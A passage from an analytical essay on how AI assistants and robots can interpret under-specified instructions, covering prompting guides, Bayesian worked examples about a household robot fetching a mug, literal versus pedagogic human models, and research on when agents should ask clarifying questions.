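OpenAI gives ordinary users simpler advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, the company's guide to ChatGPT divides a prompt into four optional parts (a goal, context, an output format and boundaries) and says that a short prompt often works.

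Anthropic recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This test should reveal missing background, but it may miss polite requests that a literal model may misread, because a colleague understands them.

### "Can you suggest some changes?"

One of Anthropic's examples is "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" (A function is a part of a program that does one particular job.) Suppose a programmer types this because she wants the function to run faster and expects the model to edit the code. A program on a colleague's computer also depends on the order in which the function lists its results. She hasn't told the model to make the function faster, edit the code or keep the results in the same order.

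She hasn't asked for the edits, so a literal model gives her a list of suggestions, much as the robot waiter confirmed that it could bring water. A model that infers her intent changes the code instead. Anthropic recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" to avoid the problem.

She also hasn't said what she means by "improve". If she complained earlier in the conversation that the program was slow, a model that infers intent can conclude that she wants it to run faster, while a literal one may just as well tidy up the variable names.

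Neither model can work out that the order of the results matters to her colleague, because nothing in the request suggests it and the colleague's program isn't among the files they can search. A better model wouldn't help unless it asked the right question. OpenAI tells users of GPT-6.2 to describe any behaviour of the code that other programs rely on.

A model can also infer the wrong thing. Another programmer may type the same sentence because she wants suggestions to choose from. The literal model gives her those suggestions, while the inferring one changes code she wanted left alone. Anthropic's general guide offers developers two opposite standing instructions for such cases, one for Claude to make changes by default and the other for it to wait for a clear request. If the model reads literally, the same sentence is under-specified for the first programmer but complete for the second.

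### Trust and other reasons for short prompts

The evidence shows that people's prompts can lack important details and that this causes failures, but not that people omit the details because they think the model is competent. At most, individual accounts suggest this, like that of the student who left it to a supposed AI tutor to organize his thoughts. No controlled experiment appears to have described the same language model as basic to some people and advanced to others, and then counted the requirements each group left out.

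The closest experiment varied the model's actual ability instead. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, analysed the prompts of 1,893 people who tried to recreate a picture with an image generator. Each submitted at least ten prompts to DALL-E 2, to the more capable DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote prompts behind the scenes. Participants didn't know which one they were using.

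People using DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts and produced closer copies than those using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got about half of the improvement. The other half came from the way people had adapted their prompts to the better model. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts, which usually added detail, removed 58% of the gain.

So people gave the more capable model more detail. But they had no description of its ability, and learned by trial and error that it could use what they added. They also had the picture in front of them and could win a bonus for a close copy, so not knowing what one wants and not caring enough to type it, two common reasons for leaving things out, hardly applied.

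Jahani and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of how much effort a prompt deserves. Let *a* be the model's capability multiplied by the user's skill, *x* the effort she puts into the prompt, and *k* the cost of each unit of effort. The quality of the result is

*1 − e^(−ax)*

and after subtracting the cost *kx*, she does best with

*x = ln(a/k) / a*

The researchers' claim that the best amount of effort rises as the model becomes more capable is true in their own formula only while *a* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. After that, the best amount falls. If *k* is 0.1, for example, it rises from 2.7 at *a* = 0.15 to 3.7 at *a* = 0.27, then falls to 2.4 at *a* = 0.9. A weak model can't do much with more detail, and a very strong one needs little of it. A person who writes a short prompt for a strong model may therefore have judged the model correctly.

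Short prompts also have causes unrelated to the model's ability. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that leaving things unsaid is a common feature of human language. People may also be lazy, or reasonably expect to fix any problem with a second message. Years of typing a few keywords into search engines may have made them used to writing briefly, although none of these studies tested that. Some people may also write short prompts because OpenAI told them it often works.

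Others don't know their own requirements. A traveller who doesn't know she needs a visa can't ask for a reminder to get one. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) uses "unknowns" for the difference between what a user has told Claude and the actual situation it has to work in. When Claude reaches one, it has to guess what the user wants. A user may leave such things out regardless of how capable she thinks the model is.

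An experiment could separate trust from most of these causes. Every participant would get the same list of needs for a trip, such as a budget, a vegetarian diet and a visa reminder, and write a prompt asking a model to plan it. Half would read that the model was basic and half that it was advanced. Laziness and old habits should shorten both groups' prompts about equally, so if the group that read "advanced" left out more of the list, the description would probably be the cause.

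### What users know about a model's ability

Even if trust does shorten prompts, this is a mistake only when the trust is misplaced, and there is little direct evidence on whether it is. The newest survey, *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), asked students how well they write prompts. It found that 70.9% said they included relevant details such as background and scope, and 67.1% were confident that they could break a complex task into steps. Nobody checked their prompts, and the researchers caution that the answers measure confidence rather than competence. Breaking a task into steps may also matter less with models that work better from a description of the result.

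Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 warns that testing the model only on simple work tends to understate its abilities, which suggests that some customers underestimate it. This is plausible, but Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in persuading people to use it for more.

People also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on models that sound too sure of themselves, the subject of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). The same person can believe a model's wrong answer about history and still doubt that it could plan a month's work. Neither belief determines whether she expects it to remind her about a visa without being asked.

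Yang's results come closer to measuring that expectation. The people who wrote the existing prompts included many requirements that models would have met anyway, which suggests that they underestimated what models do by default. But some may have known that models would meet these requirements and stated them to be safe. To find out, researchers could show people Yang's list, ask them to predict which requirements a particular model would meet unprompted, and compare the predictions with its outputs. They would have to repeat the test after each update, because the new version may meet different requirements.

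## What an agent should infer from an omission

A woman asks her household robot for a mug and doesn't say that it should be clean. She may want it for her pencils and not care, or she may assume that any sensible robot would wash a dirty mug first. Her words are the same either way, so the robot has to consider how capable she thinks it is. If she thinks it is stupid, her silence suggests that she doesn't care, because she would probably have asked for a clean mug if she wanted one. The robot can conclude much less from her silence if she thinks it is clever.

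*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) points out that a speaker who trusts her listener to make the right inferences can be more concise. A robot that receives a concise request has to work out whether the speaker left out details because she trusted it to infer them.

### When a requirement is worth mentioning

Suppose that she does want a clean mug. It makes sense for her to mention this if the loss she expects from staying silent is greater than the effort of saying it. Let *b* be the chance, in her opinion, that the robot will wash the mug unasked, *L* her loss if it doesn't, and *c* the effort of mentioning it. She should mention it if

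*(1 − b) × L > c*

This formula doesn't include what the robot would actually do. The robot may wash every mug it touches, but unless she knows that, she isn't relying on it when she says nothing.

The robot can then infer what the person wants using Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of an explanation according to how well it predicts what happened. The robot compares how often people who want a clean mug would say nothing about cleanliness with how often people who don't care would.

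The *rational speech act framework* applies this kind of reasoning to language in general. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes its three parts: a literal listener, a speaker who estimates how useful her words will be to a listener, and a pragmatic listener who works out what such a speaker must have meant.

In an example from *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), Alice tells Bob that she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate them all, but then "all" would have been more precise, so Bob concludes that she left some. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) gives an example of directions that could end at a sofa or before it. The speaker didn't say "go to the sofa", which would have been an easier way to describe the longer route, so the listener stops before the sofa. Reasoning about the speaker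 like this improved the accuracy of programs that follow instructions by up to 10%.

Both inferences assume that the speaker chose her words for a listener who would reason about them. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) relies on the same assumption with the roles reversed. In that paper an AI sends alerts to people, and the alerts work as planned only if people fill in what the AI leaves unsaid as it predicts. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes that listeners may also have to consider what the speaker knows and whether she has motives besides giving information. An agent that takes instructions also has to consider what the instructor believes about the agent.

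### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask for a mug want it clean and that the others never mention it. A dirty mug costs someone who wanted a clean one 10 units, and mentioning it costs 2. People don't weigh these costs exactly, so let a person who wants a clean mug say so with probability

*1 / (1 + e^(−0.5((1 − b) × 10 − 2)))*

The probability that a person states a detail is 50% when the expected loss from omitting it equals the effort of stating it, and it rises as the loss grows. The factor of 0.5 sets how consistently people act on the difference between the loss and the effort.

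Suppose 1,000 people think there is only a 10% chance that the robot will wash a mug unasked, and that 800 of them want a clean mug while the other 200 don't care. About 97% of the 800 say so, which leaves about 23 who don't. The 200 who don't care also say nothing. So if someone says nothing, the chance that they want a clean mug is 23 in 223, or about 10%.

Among 1,000 people who think the robot has a 95% chance of washing it, 800 care about the washing, but only 32% of those mention it. The other 543 stay silent, as do the 200 who don't care, so the chance that a silent person cares is now 73%.

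If the robot considers both opinions equally likely, the chance that she wants a clean mug is 59%. The robot may learn more about her opinion from the rest of what she says. Suppose she adds "and don't drop it". Everyone cares about this, and we can assume that people mention it with the same probabilities, 97% if they think little of the robot and 32% if they trust it. Her remark then makes a low opinion about three times as likely as a high one, so the chance that she wants a clean mug falls to 43%. A second remark of this kind would lower it to 27%.

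The robot still has to decide whether to wash the mug. Suppose washing it carries a penalty of 3 whether or not she wants it clean, and leaving it dirty carries a penalty of 10 only if she does. The robot should wash the mug when the chance that she wants it clean is above 30%, because the expected penalty for leaving it dirty is then more than 3.

| What the robot knows about her opinion | Chance that she wants a clean mug | Expected cost of not washing | Better choice | Most that a question is worth |
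|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*b* = 0.1) | 10% | 1.0 | don't wash | 0.7 |
| High (*b* = 0.95) | 73% | 7.3 | wash | 0.8 |
| Could be either | 59% | 5.9 | wash | 1.2 |
| Could be either, but she spelled out one other requirement | 43% | 4.3 | wash | 1.7 |
| Could be either, but she spelled out two others | 27% | 2.7 | don't wash | 1.9 |

The last column shows how much the robot would reduce its average loss if it could ask her and get a definite answer. At 43%, washing the mug without asking has a loss of 3. If the robot asked first, it would wash the mug only in the 43% of cases where she wants it clean, for an average loss of 1.3. Asking reduces the loss by 1.7, so the robot should ask if the loss from interrupting her is smaller than that. Asking helps most when the chance is close to 30%, where washing the mug and leaving it are about equally good.

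### Forgetful and doubtful instructors

The example leaves out people who want a clean mug but don't think to say so. This hardly matters if the instructor trusts the robot, because many such people say nothing anyway, but it matters a great deal if she doesn't. If a little over 8% of the people who want a clean mug forget to mention it, the chance that a silent instructor wants one rises from 10% to 30%, and the robot should wash the mug. If 20% forget, the chance is 47%. Speakers often overlook what seems obvious to them, so an agent should be slow to conclude that a requirement doesn't matter just because a fussy instructor didn't mention it.

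The formula also assumes that the robot will wash the mug if she tells it to, which someone who thinks little of the machine may doubt. Suppose she thinks the robot would manage it 30% of the time if told and 10% if not. Mentioning the mug then gains her only 2 units on average, which equals the effort of mentioning it, so half of the people like her who want a clean mug would stay silent. If she says nothing, the chance that she wants a clean mug is then 67%, nearly as high as for someone who trusts the robot.

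An instructor's low opinion of a machine can therefore make an omission strong evidence, if she thinks the machine lacks common sense, or weak evidence, if she thinks it can't use what she tells it. Kunde's explanation for why people wrote less useful symptom reports for a chatbot assumes they held the second belief.

### Literal and pedagogic humans

An agent that draws a conclusion from an instructor's omission assumes that she chose her words with the agent in mind. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when this assumption is wrong.

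In their terms, a *literal human* simply pursues her own goal, while a *pedagogic human* acts to teach a watching robot what the goal is. A *literal robot* assumes that the human it watches is literal, and a *pedagogic robot* assumes that she is teaching. "Literal" can be confusing here because it describes how the human acts and doesn't mean taking words at face value. Nobody in their examples gives verbal instructions, so the results apply to omissions by analogy.

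In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees someone stay on the pavement. If it started out thinking the grass was as likely to be allowed as forbidden, a literal robot now puts the chance that it is forbidden at two-thirds, whereas a pedagogic robot is certain. Staying off the grass is like leaving a requirement out of an instruction, and the pedagogic robot infers more from it.

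Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations rank in the same order in every game where the human and the robot have the same payoff, though some combinations may tie.

| Human | Robot | Why the pair does at least as well as the next one |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pedagogic | this robot is the best response to a pedagogic human |
| pedagogic | literal | a pedagogic human improves on what a literal human does with this robot |
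| literal | literal | this robot is the best response to a literal human |
| literal | pedagogic | (last) |

A robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build a literal robot, one that assumes the person isn't trying to teach it.

The theorem supports this for a designer who wants to avoid the worst outcome, but not necessarily for one who wants the best average result. Suppose the payoffs in the table are 100, 60, 59 and 58. Choosing the pedagogic robot loses 1 point if the human is literal and gains 40 if she is pedagogic, so it is better on average if more than about one person in 41 is pedagogic. The theorem is consistent with these payoffs and with others that favour the literal robot.

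The evidence from people supported the pedagogic robot less than the theorem did. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The robots then had to infer the rules from what people did.

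As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though chance could explain that difference. In simulations, where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot had done better than the literal one.

Real teachers don't follow the pedagogic model exactly. It described 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did, and the rest looked more like people playing for themselves. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after this drop, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

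In Milli and Dragan's study, a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's demonstrations much better but didn't improve the robot's inferences. The robot appears to have used the same mixture for everybody, so a good estimate of how pedagogic each person is might still help.

They also proved that one model can predict people's behaviour better than another but be worse for inferring what they want. One exponent in the proof is misprinted, but the tables it uses support the claim. In their example, the better model predicts behaviour perfectly. It is worse for inferring goals only because the robot assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the other model happens to compensate for this error. Similarly, a robot could know exactly how people ask for mugs and still misinterpret a request that doesn't mention cleanliness,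 because it was wrong about how many people want a clean one.

### Inferring how much independence the speaker expects

Sumers and colleagues had more success when they let the agent estimate what the speaker assumed. They studied advice about mushrooms that differ in colour and pattern, some valuable and others harmful. The speaker can give an *instruction*, which names the mushroom to pick, or a *description*, which gives the value of one feature, such as being spotted. An instruction is ideal if the listener will visit only the patch the speaker can see, but a description is more useful if the listener will later have to choose alone in patches neither of them has seen.

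The *horizon* is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the advice. It stands for how independently the speaker expects the listener to act. For a horizon of *H*, the model's speaker gives the visible patch a weight of 1/*H* and future patches the remaining 1 − 1/*H*.

The listener must know the horizon to decide how far the advice applies. "Pick the spotted red one" may reflect only what was in the patch, whereas a description of how much spots are worth applies everywhere. A listener that doesn't know the horizon can infer it together with the speaker's preferences. An instruction suggests that the speaker expects to supervise closely, and a description suggests that she expects the listener to act alone. The robot in the mug example made a similar inference from the remark about not dropping the mug.

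In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists, choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. They saw how many unknown patches each tourist would visit. Nearly all used both kinds, with more instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and more descriptions otherwise. Sumers and colleagues then gave the 2,772 pieces of advice to several artificial listeners and measured how well each listener would choose in future patches, and how much reward it lost over 25 choices if it also learned from experience.

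| Listener | Average future reward | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Received no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Took the advice literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumed a fixed horizon (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 | 9.76 and 9.67 |
| Knew the real horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Inferred the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

At first, the listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that knew it. People didn't follow the theory exactly, so what a speaker said was sometimes a better guide than her tourist's itinerary. Once the listeners could also learn from experience, the one that knew the horizon did slightly better.

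Even the listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did better than the literal listener, although their assumption was wrong for most tourists. This is some evidence against the worry that a wrong estimate is worse than none. Estimating may have worked here, though it did not for Milli and Dragan's robot, because the choice between an instruction and a description is a clear clue to the horizon. It is much harder to tell from someone's path across coloured tiles whether she is teaching.

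However, the speakers in this experiment knew from the itinerary how independent the listener would be, so they didn't have to form their own opinion of its common sense. They also chose from menus, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could infer an instructor's opinion of it from the wording of an ordinary request. An agent that tried would also have to allow for habit, since some people, like some of Lukin's users, are more talkative than others.

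People may not draw this inference reliably themselves. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which listeners who heard a speaker leave out a necessary adjective expected that speaker to be uninformative again. They didn't draw a comparable conclusion about a speaker who had used too many adjectives. In the mug example, the robot learns from this kind of unnecessary detail.

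### The cost of a wrong estimate

In the mug example, a wrong estimate of the woman's opinion of the robot can be worse than no estimate. A robot that inferred nothing from her silence would keep to the original 80% and wash every mug, at a cost of 3. If it wrongly decides that she has a low opinion of it, it leaves the mug dirty, at an expected cost of 7.3. The opposite mistake is less serious. If the robot wrongly decides that she trusts it, it washes the mug at a cost of 3, when leaving it dirty would have cost 1 on average. With these numbers, it should be nearly 70% sure that her opinion is low before it leaves the mug dirty.

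*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) makes a related recommendation for cases where a robot is wrong about what the human could have chosen. For example, a shopper takes a flashy package because she has no way of judging the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. At worst, a robot can infer the opposite of what somebody wants. Some wrong assumptions do less harm than others, so the paper recommends deliberately erring towards those. Similarly, a traveller who has never heard of a visa requirement can't ask to be reminded about it. An agent that thinks she could have asked will take her silence to mean that she doesn't want a reminder.

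It is less clear how much harm a small error in the model of a person can do. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that tiny, specially constructed biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about what the person wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Improving the model should then help, though the guarantee doesn't cover someone whose behaviour breaks those assumptions.

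An agent that does without an estimate and uses a standard model of people is still making an assumption, which may be wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how simulated people were irrational with robots that always used a standard model of noisy but rational choice. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. A robot using the standard model infers that the larger one isn't worth much more to her.

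Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, arguing that a robot is easier to correct if it treats people's actions as signals. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants. Her next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

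Suppose she wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that ignores signalling assumes that people who want B do this half the time. If its initial belief in A was *b*, its updated belief is at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is below one-half whenever *b* was below one-third. In that case the robot builds B, and she has no move that would stop it. A robot that expects signals infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which would have been unambiguous, so it builds A.

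Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that this makes the robot more responsive regardless of how accurate its model of the human is. But a more responsive robot isn't always more accurate. Someone who wants B and casually puts her block at the side will get A, which is the mistake Milli and Dragan warned about. Knowing how the robot will interpret her actions gives a person more control over it, but without that knowledge she may send it signals by accident.

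### Asking

The robot can avoid much of this by asking the woman whether she wants a clean mug, which doesn't require knowing what she thinks of the robot. In the example, when the robot is unsure of her opinion and she has mentioned no other requirement, a definite answer about the mug saves it 1.2 on average, while finding out her opinion would save only about 0.45. But her opinion affects how the robot should interpret everything else she leaves out, and it can't ask her 20 questions about every task.

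The idea of weighing the expected benefit of information against the burden of getting it goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer to a possible question is. It then asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it.

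*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on planning household tasks. The method met people's preferences 13% to 15% better than a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked a fifth as many. A common alternative is to keep asking until the agent is reasonably certain what the user wants. This leads to questions whose answers wouldn't change what the agent does, and it doesn't account for the possibility that users will correct a mistake without being asked.

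The delay a question causes also varies. A robot that asks about the mug before it leaves loses less time than one that comes back from the kitchen to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent can find the missing information itself, the person has more time for the other tasks. If it has to ask, it may be able to do other work while it waits.

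In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models ask the right speaker for clarification. The model built structures from coloured blocks for two simulated speakers, who each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. "Pragmatic Pia" left out a colour or number only when the builder could safely reuse the one from the previous structure. With "Literal Lisa", reusing it was wrong for 8 of the 12. Here too, "literal" describes the speaker, and means that a builder can rely only on what she says. The model gained 10 points for a correct structure, and lost 10 for a wrong one and 5 for asking a question.

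A builder who knew the two speakers would never ask Pia a question and would always ask Lisa one. Asking about each of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions earns 60 points, while guessing every time loses 40.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

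Gemini asked about almost every omission and so wasted nearly 60 points on Pia, while GPT-5.1 hardly asked at all. In a separate experiment where models rated their confidence after each structure, GPT-5.1's ratings distinguished the speakers most clearly. Apparently, the models could recognize an unreliable speaker but didn't use this to decide when to ask.

Half of the people who did a similar task asked at least one question. This half asked questions in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, although they received no answers. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

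A builder could fill in what one speaker left out more reliably than what the other did, and could learn this from the feedback after each structure. An agent doesn't always get such feedback. For example, the woman who wanted the mug for her pencils may never mention that the robot needn't have washed it.

### Correcting the instructor's belief

Most agents that interpret incomplete instructions don't estimate what the instructor thinks of the agent. The agent in *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), for instance, uses a person's movements and the task to work out what she wants. That is enough if only one interpretation of the request makes sense, but it doesn't tell the agent whether she left something out because she trusted the agent.

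In the closest recent work, *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that estimates what its teacher thinks it knows. The teacher sorts cards into two bins according to a rule, for example that red cards go in one bin, blue cards go in the other, and green cards can go in either. After each card, the learner comments on what it has understood. A teacher who thinks the learner has already grasped that the rule is about colour may not show it the cards that would rule out shape. When the learner estimates that the teacher is wrong about what it knows, it names what she seems to be teaching and adds that another rule is still possible.

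Thirty people taught this learner, which modelled their beliefs, and two others that did not. To keep the comparison fair, the other two also made two comments at a time on some turns, but only about how certain they were. People chose more informative cards after two comments from the first learner than they did with either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others). Which learner they taught made no reliable difference to how long they took or how confident they felt, and many said that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

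This learner both estimates and corrects the teacher's belief. An agent can also try to set that belief from the start by stating what it can do, as the companies' prompting guides do for developers who read them. One sentence in the chatbot Lisa's welcome message changed how customers wrote, so such statements can work, at least when people see them.

A statement about ability may not be enough. If the robot says "I can wash mugs", the woman still doesn't know whether it will wash them unasked, so she can't decide whether to mention them. The robot could settle this by saying either "I do only what you tell me" or "I wash dirty mugs unless you tell me not to". If she hears either sentence, the robot can interpret her silence much better.

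The two sentences differ in what happens if she doesn't hear them. A robot that does only what it is told will bring dirty mugs to people who trusted it to wash them. One that washes by default will at worst wash a mug that didn't need it. If she does hear that it washes by default, she can tell it not to wash the mug she wants for her pencils. Telling it takes 2 units of effort and saves 3.
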